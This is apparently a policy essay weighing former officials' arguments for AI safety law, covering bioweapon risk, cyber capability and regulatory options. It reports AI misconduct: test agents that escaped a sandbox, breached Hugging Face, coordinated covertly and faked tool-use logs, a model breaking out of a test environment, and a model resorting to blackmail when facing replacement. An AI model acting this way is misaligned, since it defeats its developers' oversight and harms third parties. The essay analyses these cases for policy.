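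Specialists are similarly divided. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners. Twenty-five of them, mostly CBRN experts, answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development or would do so within two to three years, and 12 per cent thought it unlikely ever to do so. They broadly agreed that AI can design pathogens, but many added that designing a pathogen is easy compared with producing and spreading it.

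One person's answer could shift these percentages by about four points. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, which probably reached people who already considered AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, supported the researchers. Shanahan co-wrote the foreword.

Nearly all of this evidence is about biology, although the former officials and the statutes often group CBRN weapons together. In the survey, 64 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the misuse of biology, compared with 41 per cent for chemistry. A nuclear weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply. The argument is best understood as one about biological weapons that applies less strongly to chemical ones.

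### The attackers nobody can deter

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues observe that the ability to make biological weapons and the motive to use them have rarely coincided. Most states able to make them have chosen not to use them, because they feared disgrace or an outbreak among their own people. Those who would have used them mostly lacked the skill. Even modest help from AI could weaken this protection if it reached people who want to use such weapons.

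Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the United States can threaten a state with retaliation if it can quickly trace an attack, but that individuals and small groups are harder to deter. An outbreak may also look natural for weeks, and investigators may never agree on its source. She recalled that the analysis of the September 2001 attacks listed a failure of imagination first among the reasons they were not prevented.

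Her study discusses two historical cases. The first is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995 and also tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. The cult had money, members with scientific training and a strong motive, but according to the study, those other attempts failed because of specific gaps in knowledge that current AI systems could plausibly have filled. The second is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected seventeen others. The study treats them as the work of an insider with laboratory access.

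Only the cult fits the argument well. An insider of that kind already has the skill and the materials, and a state programme can hire its own experts. The people with most to gain are those in between, who have some scientific background but lack expertise at the frontier. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls them "somewhat capable groups". Anthropic's generalist biologists resemble them more closely than the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial do, so the trial is less reassuring about such groups than its headline result suggests. But nobody knows how many of these groups want a biological weapon, and very few are on record. The specialists whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed disagreed about whether small groups or states were the main threat.

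Mandatory testing would address only part of this problem, because a test before release can show that a model is dangerous but cannot identify who later misuses it. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore also want developers to monitor for misuse and report incidents. Most of their study covers how to respond when prevention fails, including monitoring wastewater, tracing the source of an attack and developing treatments quickly. They recommend working towards guardrails while remaining sceptical that these will be effective.

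### Who pays, and what testing can do about it

A company that neglects its computer security may well be the next victim of an attack, so it has a commercial reason to spend money on security. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues contrast this with biosecurity, where the costs are "almost entirely externalized". If a terrorist used a model to start an epidemic, the harm would fall on the public and governments, with little direct harm to the developer.

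The possible scale of the harm makes it hard to remedy afterwards. Covid-19 caused at least seven million reported deaths, and the International Monetary Fund estimated the lost output at about $13.8 trillion through 2024. A court could find a developer liable for an epidemic of that size, but the developer could pay no more than it owned. Its expected losses would therefore be smaller than society's, even under a strict liability law. This is the soundest step in the argument and does not depend on any estimate of what the models can do.

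"Almost entirely" is still slightly too strong. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues themselves note that customers' trust matters to AI companies and that several companies already test for biological risks. The companies evidently have some incentive to test, whether from reputation, fear of lawsuits or their staff's convictions.

Those incentives may not be enough. Wiener argued in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments". Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point to lapses. OpenAI released its GPT-4.1 model in 2025 without a published safety report, and in the summer of 2026 no company scored better than C+ on the Future of Life Institute's safety index. The missing report is good evidence that a company can drop a voluntary practice when it likes. The grades are weaker evidence because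 the institute also campaigns.

They propose a federal framework that would require developers to test models before release. A federal body, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the standards. Companies that accepted independent audits could receive tax credits or some protection from liability. Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the large AI firms she had consulted wanted rules on testing and reporting so that they would know the limits within which they could work. She also said that the programme needs new legislation. Her study is less favourable to action by the states, on the grounds that it would probably produce inconsistent requirements.

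Showing that voluntary tests are inadequate does not show that compulsory ones would work. A law can make a company run a test and publish the result, but the test may still be a poor measure of danger. The written tests suggested much greater uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory. A regulator relying on the written tests alone might restrict a model that gives an attacker little practical help. But a small laboratory trial could miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues conclude that policy should adapt to repeated testing in physical laboratories, which favours a law that lets a standards body choose the tests.

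Many relevant tools would also fall outside a law on frontier models. Scientists design biological molecules with specialised AI systems trained on genetic or protein data. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 3 per cent of these systems have safeguards, and anyone can download some of the most capable. A threshold based on computing power alone, like those in California and New York, is likely to miss most of these systems. The study therefore proposes adding a threshold for biological capability.

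### The comparison with nuclear control

Several of the people making this argument gained their expertise in nuclear policy, and Rice's remark relies on an unstated comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, owned it and kept it secret, whereas private companies develop frontier models and sell access to them.

The comparison is sound in some respects. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they do it in large data centres that are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant, so a regulator knows where to look. A single failure could also kill a great many people, so it is unwise to wait for a disaster before writing rules, as governments have often done with less dangerous products.

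AI models can be inspected to some extent, as nuclear material is. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons, and outsiders can examine a model while it is still on its developer's servers. Sherwood-Randall said that government facilities had already tested models from the leading American laboratories for nuclear and biological risks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, she belonged to a small Harvard group whose proposals led to the Nunn–Lugar programme for securing Soviet nuclear weapons. She cites the programme, which began with academics and two senators, one from each party, as evidence that Congress can act on a danger of this kind.

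The comparison fails once a model leaves its developer's control. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can measure, but a model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place. Google DeepMind's experience with AlphaFold 3, a tool that predicts the structure of biological molecules, shows how hard it can be to keep such a file private even without a theft. The company at first restricted access, scientists objected in an open letter, and within six months it had released the code and the weights. Nobody can recall a model after that, so inspection has to come before release to do much good.

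Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. Governments kept nuclear weapons inside classified programmes and were under little pressure to profit from them. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so each has a reason to release its model before the others do. Former officials see this competition as an argument for binding rules, because a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose business to one that does not. A regulator also has to deal with companies that own the technology and employ most of the people who understand it.

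Civilian use causes the greatest difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 could distinguish nuclear power from nuclear weapons, however imperfectly, but biology has no such dividing line, because researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments with the same equipment and methods that could be used to make weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors or other means of verification. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that these risks will be harder to govern than either nuclear or cyber threats.

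Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that the country would need the same private companies to produce its defences, and that overly strict rules on them could leave it without treatments in an epidemic. A government could severely restrict plutonium without that risk. Her study therefore combines compulsory testing with financial incentives and public investment in biotechnology, and does not propose state control of the technology.

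## The argument from cyberattack and AI systems out of control

A cyberattack requires no laboratory work, whereas making a virus requires growing cells, even with a chatbot's advice. A model that can write and run software can find a weakness in a network, break in and move on to the next machine by itself. Tests on a computer therefore come much closer to measuring the real danger than written tests do in biology. They also point to the possibility of an attack that no person ordered, which the weapons argument mostly leaves out.

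Former heads of American cyber agencies have warned about both cyberattacks and AI systems out of control. Only some of them want new laws, and a law that deals with one danger can easily miss the other.

### Attacks with and without an attacker

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy contrasts two cyberattacks. In the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign of November 2025, human attackers used Anthropic's Claude and directed and oversaw its work. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to. The institute considers this the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and completing an attack against its developer's intentions.

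When people use a model to carry out a cyberattack, the developer can help most by controlling who has access to it. A law can require developers to test a model's hacking ability before release, check who their customers are, watch for suspicious use and protect the model from theft. The police can also pursue the attacker, at least in countries that cooperate.

Checking customers achieves nothing if nobody ordered the attack. The harm may also come before release, while the company is training or testing the model. The useful duties then apply inside the company, which would have to isolate the systems that run its models, watch what the models do there, keep a working way to stop them and tell the authorities when something goes wrong.

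A ransomware gang could rent a model that its developer had contained perfectly throughout testing. A developer could also lose control of a prototype it never meant to sell, even if it vetted every customer. A few duties, such as independent audits of a company's security, help in both situations, but most help mainly in one.

### What the models can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on a simulated network attack that takes 32 steps. One model completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, but even one complete run shows that the model can carry a long simulated attack through to the end. A simulation cannot show how the same model would fare against a company whose security staff noticed the intrusion and tried to stop it.

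Much of the other evidence comes from the developers. In *Former national cyber director* (2026), Kemba Walden, who was acting national cyber director at the White House, cites an 83 per cent first-attempt success rate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in creating exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). In *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I.* (2026), Jen Easterly, who directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) under President Biden, repeats Anthropic's statement that the model found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software. Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber, noted in *Interview Only w/ Miriam Vogel & Anne Neuberger* (2026), an episode of The Chuck Toddcast, that specialists were arguing fiercely over how much of this was marketing.

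OpenAI's classification of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 is harder to dismiss as publicity. The company rated Astra Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The rating therefore commits the company to delaying its own work.

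The danger may not come only from the newest models. Lawfare describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used software to coordinate older commercial models and freely downloadable ones in a search for unknown flaws. For a similar reason, Risky Business doubts in *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* that giving access to the most advanced models in stages will have much effect. This is a real problem for laws that apply only above a computing threshold, though such laws may still slow down attackers who lack the skill to get as much out of an older model.

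The practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 87 per cent of whom were serving or had served in the US government, worried more about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control. Seventy-two per cent put misuse by adversaries among their top three threats, while 39 per cent chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI. They were optimistic about AI-enabled defence but expected attackers to benefit first.

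Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was still 33 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, a range too wide to plan around. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, so the incident cannot explain these answers.

### What former cyber officials want done

Of these officials, Easterly has made the clearest request for legislation, although her former agency, CISA, was not a regulator. After leaving office, she told Just Security that CISA had been a voluntary agency and that she was proud of what it achieved through cooperation. Her best example was Log4j, a severe software flaw that emerged in December 2021. Researchers shared ways attackers might exploit it, CISA and its partners passed them on, and companies built defences in time to prevent the worst attacks.

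By June 2026, Easterly thought cooperation was too weak for frontier models. Trump had just signed an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government 30 days' early access to a new model. She welcomed it as a first step, but argued that a voluntary scheme could not guarantee that government experts would see a model before release, when competition gives the company the most reason to hurry. She added that an executive order lasts only as long as the administration that issued it.

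She asked Congress for "focused, durable obligations for the most advanced models", including safety and security testing, secure development practices and controls on deployment. She called the draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were preparing "a promising sign". The draft was not yet public, so she was supporting a federal law of that general type, not the text they introduced in July.

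Easterly compares a model with proven hacking ability to pathogens, certain chemicals and nuclear materials, because the government wants to know who has such things before they are widely available. The comparison supports rules on access, and her article is mostly about adversaries obtaining dangerous tools. It has little to do with a model that attacks while its developer still has it.

She addressed that danger after the Hugging Face incident, in *Guardrails Aren't Optional*. She wrote that frontier AI was beginning to carry out sophisticated cyber tasks independently instead of assisting human operators. She argued that developers of the most capable systems should be "held to the highest standards", including secure test environments, continuous monitoring and open disclosure of failures. These standards fit the incident much better than her June list does, but she does not say who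 should hold developers to them, and she names no law. Her explicit request for legislation concerns misuse, and she has not said what legal consequences autonomous attacks should have.

Neuberger also believes in binding rules, but mostly for infrastructure operators. After criminals forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, her team looked for old safety regulations that could cover computer security. Railways already had rules on who could hold the key to a mechanical signal box. After briefing 57 railway chief executives on the threat, the White House worked with the regulator to update those rules to require stronger logins and monitoring. She says the same method worked for pipelines, ports, airports and water systems.

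Water is a poor example, because the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its cybersecurity requirement in 2023 after several states and water associations sued. Old statutes do not always give officials as much authority as they hope. Neuberger's method also places duties on infrastructure operators, who are the potential victims, rather than on AI developers. When her interviewer, Chuck Todd, asked whether AI needed a new law, she replied that laws trail technology by so long that she usually looks for other ways to protect the public. She did think the models themselves had to be safe, and she wanted the government to call the companies together and tell them what it expected, with regulation as the alternative.

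Walden asks for investment and partnership. Private companies and poorly funded local agencies run most American infrastructure, and she wants incentives to help the smaller operators replace old technology. Mythos had broken out of a test environment before she wrote in April, and she treated the escape as an opportunity for companies and policymakers to work together on better security. She proposes no binding rules for developers in the article.

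Retired General Paul Nakasone, who led both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, has spoken about AI in more general terms. In 2023, while still serving, he said the country had to find safeguards so that AI would not "attack the foundations of our nation" (Edwards, *Gen. Paul Nakasone & Jen Easterly Share Thoughts on AI, Cybersecurity*, 2023). He joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 (Fortune, *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility*, 2024). In early 2026 he called for new partners, techniques and technologies against foreign adversaries (Kelly, *The Former Head of NSA on the Future of U.S. Cybersecurity*). In these remarks he neither called for nor opposed a law on AI developers.

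He also appeared in March 2026 with three other former NSA directors, Keith Alexander, Mike Rogers and Tim Haugh. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026), the four debated whether legislation was the right tool against the most serious cyber threats. Former directors of the same agency can evidently disagree about this even when the regulation of AI companies is not at issue. Easterly's view is therefore best read as that of one well-informed former official rather than of her profession.

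### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype could hack. It had reduced the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour. The models ran as many agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the agents found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's working systems, apparently to do better on the test.

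OpenAI published its own account, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's summary of their August findings, about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Some agents also explored ways to conceal their actions, including by faking records of their tool use. The reviewers found successful fakes in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined and described them as small in scale.

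Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing where it had come from. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Because OpenAI did not know about the attack, it could not promptly stop it, which makes this a clear case of loss of control.

Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, called the Hugging Face breach the most consequential hack since the Morris Worm of 1988, a program that spread itself across the early internet (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). His claim is more convincing as a judgement of novelty than as a ranking by damage, which would be hard to defend given how many hospitals and companies ransomware has shut down since. OpenAI's failure was not isolated, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues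 list several other incidents from July and August in which models broke through their boundaries, including three that Anthropic disclosed and one with a Chinese model.

### The letter of 30 July

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, fifteen people told President Trump in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that they "could not have asked for a clearer warning shot". They presented the incident as part of a series that included Mythos's hacking ability and a controlled 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. They concluded that developers cannot count on their models to act as planned, and that today's safeguards may be too weak to make up for this.

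They first asked for an investigation, with independent auditors, into how the breach had happened. They hoped the findings would then support executive action providing for meaningful evaluation before deployment, oversight of the release of dangerous models, and transparency about companies' internal capabilities, testing and incidents. They did not ask for a statute. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated the next day, asked Congress to investigate and objected to the absence of legally binding standards.

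The letter to Trump is weak evidence of what former defence officials think. It lists the signers' current positions, nearly all in advocacy, research or policy work, and does not mention anyone's past service. Brad Carson, the first signer and head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was under secretary of the Army and later acting under secretary of defence for personnel in the Obama administration. He knows how a large department works, but that experience gives him no special authority on how agents escape from a test environment. The signers claimed no such authority and based their argument on the incident itself.

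Another signer, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, went further in an article published the same day, writing that the incident "shattered the premise that existing safety practices are sufficient" to contain frontier systems (Branch, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, 2026). The incident did show that OpenAI's practices were insufficient, but whether a law would have improved them depends on the duties it imposed.

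### What the proposed duties would have changed

California's SB 53 was already in force when the agents escaped, and its duties to publish protocols and report incidents did not prevent the escape. They might not have done so because a company can publish a poor protocol and follow it faithfully. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

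Mandatory testing before release would not have prevented the incident either. The agents escaped during a test, and one of the two models was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. A law that required more tests of hacking ability, with safeguards turned down to measure the worst case, could lead to more escapes unless it also set standards for test environments. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology also notes that government evaluators could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

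A duty to contain models securely during testing is more promising. Representative Greg Casar, who questioned OpenAI about the incident, wrote that the company's reply revealed significant errors, including improper sandboxing, or faulty isolation of the test environment (Casar). An independent auditor might well have found such errors beforehand. The auditor would probably have missed the unknown flaw that the agents used, since nobody else had found it, but good isolation has several layers so that a single flaw is not enough for a model to escape.

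Reporting duties would have changed little in this case. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI told the public two or three days after finding the evidence, about as fast as New York's 72-hour rule will require. Such a rule cannot shorten the time a company takes to discover a reportable incident. It is more useful when a company would prefer to say nothing.

Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either here. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore plausibly have argued that it did not have to report to California. Ordinary cyberattacks have raised a similar problem of definition. Congress passed a law on reporting them in 2022, but the Institute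 for Security and Technology observed four years later that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Monitoring is the duty most likely to have shortened the attack. In an earlier letter, Casar asked OpenAI about reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. If those reports are right, a legal requirement to close this gap would not be very hard to write. Hundreds of agents that should have been working alone were posting tens of thousands of messages to one another, and an automatic alarm for that kind of traffic would probably have gone off early. The faked records are a reason for caution, because monitoring is less reliable when agents learn to hide their actions.

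An alarm would also have made a shutdown requirement useful, because a "kill switch" of the sort proposed in Congress does nothing until someone knows there is a reason to press it. The practitioners in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey were doubtful that operators could detect an agent exceeding its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight per cent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 per cent thought it difficult or impossible.

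The incident therefore supports a law that covers containment and monitoring inside the company and lets outsiders check both. It gives much less support to rules about release, which make up two of the three elements in the letter to Trump and much of what Easterly asked for in June.

### Whether existing law and better security would be enough

Trump said on 14 September that the government already had sufficient criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. Two days later, his Pentagon technology chief, Emil Michael, said of the incident, "I don't know what kind of regulation would stop that from happening." He preferred to enforce existing laws when products fail (BOL News, *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*). A monitoring law could have ended the attack sooner even if it had not prevented it, which partly answers Michael's objection.

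Existing criminal law works best when a person is responsible for the crime. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), notes that current statutes already apply to attacks carried out with AI, and that the June order signals an intention to prioritise such prosecutions. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's network is as guilty as someone who does it without one. Catching attackers is harder. In Neuberger's example, the Colonial Pipeline attackers were in St Petersburg.

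The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally enter computers without permission. Prosecutors used it to convict the student who released the Morris Worm. No one has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, so it is hard to see whom prosecutors could charge. Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence, and the risk of such lawsuits gives developers some reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to find out who caused it. Hugging Face could not identify the source until OpenAI traced the activity to its own test.

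The case for relying on better security is stronger. Sean Cairncross, the serving national cyber director, said in September that AI models were "dragging to the surface" problems that had gone unaddressed for decades, such as outdated equipment (MeriTalk, *Cairncross*). He wanted to fix them without a "top-down regulatory regime". Officials who served under Biden support his diagnosis. Walden wrote about the same backlog, and Easterly thinks the United States has a software quality problem more than a cybersecurity problem. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, which also shows that good defence works, though it is a technology company and a rural water utility would probably have done worse.

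Better defences help against every attacker, including one who uses an old model or a foreign model that no American law can reach. Safeguards on models may even prevent defenders from using them to investigate an attack, as Representative Andy Ogles (2026), who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, pointed out to OpenAI. AEI, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, proposes in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game* that defenders get the most capable models first and that government and developers coordinate more closely.

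None of this settles who should make the developer improve its own security. Casar's letter suggests that ordinary competence at OpenAI might have been enough to prevent the attack, and opponents of new rules can fairly cite that. But OpenAI could have shown that competence without a law, and it did not. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues had assumed that companies look after their computer security because they may be the next victim. In July the faulty test environment belonged to one company and the intruders ended up in another's systems, so that incentive was weaker than they had assumed. OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national safety requirements (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

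The government had already shown in June how much it could do with its existing powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could no longer provide two of its models to any foreign person without a licence. The company concluded that it had to shut them down for everyone, and they stayed off for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Rasser complains that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging a model's security risks, so officials must choose between doing very little and stopping a model's use completely. Such an order also restricts who may use a model, so it would have done little about agents that were out of control inside a developer's own test system.

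## What kinds of law they ask for

Former officials have endorsed very different measures. Some want companies to let auditors in, and at least two have called for a ban on a whole class of future systems. A newspaper may describe all of them as backers of AI safety law despite these differences. Many supporters of AI safety legislation want a new law to do less than the government did in June, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to shut down two models.

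### Five measures, from weakest to strongest

The proposals fall into five rough kinds, which differ mainly in who decides whether a model is safe enough.

| Measure | What the company must do | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish a safety plan and tell the authorities about serious incidents | The company |
| Mandatory testing and independent audit | Test its models and let outsiders check the work | The company, with outsiders checking its claims |
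| Government-set binding standards | Meet safety requirements that a public body has written | The public body, through general rules |
| Licensing, or a power to stop a release | Get approval first, or withdraw a model on order | An official or judge, one model at a time |
| Prohibition | Not build the system at all | The legislature, in advance |

A single bill can contain several of these. The FRONTIER Act, for example, combines incident reporting and independent review with a power to suspend a company's work. The order is approximate, because a company might find a quick licence less burdensome than a strict standard and yearly audits.

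Licensing requires a company to show that its model is safe, and any delay keeps the model off the market. If the government instead has the power to stop a release, it has to show that the model is dangerous, and delay helps the company.

The state laws are among the weaker measures. California and New York mainly require disclosure and reporting. Illinois adds annual compliance audits, which begin in 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

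Easterly and Sherwood-Randall want more than disclosure. Easterly asked for mandatory testing and controls on deployment. Sherwood-Randall wants companies to test against federal standards, but she would reward independent audits with tax credits instead of requiring them. Her proposal is therefore stronger than the Illinois law on standards but weaker on audits. Shanahan and Weber endorsed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, though neither man mentioned that provision.

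### Audits and the article by Buchanan and Ball

Ben Buchanan and Dean Ball advised the White House on AI under different presidents. Buchanan held several posts there from 2021 to 2025, including special adviser for AI, according to the biographical note to a *Foreign Affairs* article he wrote with Collins. Ball worked in the Trump White House in 2025 and helped draft its AI Action Plan.

*A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, published in the *New York Times* on 4 May 2026, was written by people known as policy advisers, not as soldiers or intelligence officers. It argued that AI already posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington lacked urgency. It warned that unless Washington changed course, AI systems would overwhelm the ability of a "distracted and sclerotic" government to manage them.

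Their request to Congress was more modest than this language suggests. They wanted mandatory audits of developers' "safety claims and processes" by "independent expert bodies overseen by the government", as quoted in Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*. Such an audit mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, such as a promise to protect its model weights from theft. A company that has promised very little can pass easily. An auditor reviewing its processes might notice this, but would have no power to demand better promises.

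Ball had explained a month earlier, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, why he would not go much further. He rejected a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's because he thought the risks of a general-purpose technology were too varied for one body to handle, and because he feared that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on that body. He was equally against nationalising the companies, partly because a government project might be unable to employ foreign researchers, who by his account make up as much as half the research staff at the leading laboratories. But he did not think the hands-off approach that had worked for the internet would work for models like Mythos, so he favoured private verification as a middle course.

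Dossier, which is hostile to the article, calls the audits a "regulatory moat" because their fixed costs would mean little to Google or Anthropic but could ruin a start-up with seven engineers. A revenue threshold like New York's would remove most of this problem, since the start-up would fall far below it. Dossier's other objection is harder to answer. Most people who can evaluate a frontier model work for the companies or for organisations the companies fund, so truly independent auditors may be scarce. Buchanan himself is an outside adviser to Anthropic, as the article disclosed.

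### Standards set by the government

The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 did not want to measure companies against their own promises. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published, the signers made three demands:

- The government, "not AI companies", should set mandatory and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent auditing of models should be compulsory.
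- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules of their own.

The signers called this the minimum they would expect from a federal framework. They also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The mention of internal use matters because the Hugging Face incident began inside OpenAI.

The former officials did not ask for licensing or a ban. An enforceable standard could still keep a noncompliant model off the market, depending on the penalties Congress chose.

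Twenty organisations and five individuals signed the letter. It is relevant to this debate only because one of the organisations, CommonDefense.us, is a veterans' group. The letter mentions national security once, in passing, and never mentions military experience. The group's signature is therefore evidence of what some veterans want, but not of how dangerous the models are.

The demand for a federal floor divides people who otherwise agree that Congress should act. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. This argument is awkward for anyone who backs a state law on security grounds. The coalition answers that Congress might replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one, which is a reasonable fear since Congress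 has passed nothing so far.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, describes in more detail what government standards might contain. The national laboratories and the federal agencies for standards, defence, intelligence and health would publish a scale of hazard levels for AI within six months and set safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. A team of federal examiners would work inside each leading company with full access to its models, much as Defense Department inspectors work inside weapons factories.

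The proposal supposedly rests on "decades of national security expertise", but it names no author, so readers cannot tell whose expertise it is and have to judge the proposal on its contents. It has the advantage of letting examiners see a model while the company is still building it. The hazard scale is less convincing, because a pathogen's danger is fairly stable, whereas a model's changes with the tools its user connects to it. The laboratory trial with novices also showed how hard it is to measure uplift, even for one model at one time.

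### A power to stop a release

Trump's June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ball thought the administration had created a licensing system anyway. He wrote in *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the government had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. He complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval, and he believed the administration did not know either. He expected it to refuse every request until it had a standard to apply.

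Ball still thought the government was right to worry about catastrophic risk, but he objected to official discretion without published rules. A former official who asks only for a "power to stop dangerous models" does not answer that objection, because such a power works well only if a standard already exists.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release its model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, for example because the agency had too few staff.

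Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. Buchanan and Ball want independent bodies to do this kind of checking under government oversight. An intelligence agency can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge of weapons, but the public may never learn why the agency passed or failed a model. Independent auditors can publish more, but they have less of that secret knowledge to test against.

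By the end of November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading developer Anthropic, had also said that the government should be able to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the casualty and damage thresholds that New York's law also uses. The department did not need a judge's approval for the June shutdown, which would probably have been harder under this draft. The bill would also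 override some state laws.

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* prints the full text.

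The signers include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, and Susan Rice, who was President Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mullen was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Obama and George W. Bush, which made him the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that Prince Harry, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than a thousand others also signed.

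Taken literally, the statement Mullen and Rice supported calls for the strongest of the five measures. But it defines superintelligence only in a line of its preamble, and it names no country, regulator or penalty. It also could not have endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, because the first such bill, according to its drafters, reached a parliament eleven months later.

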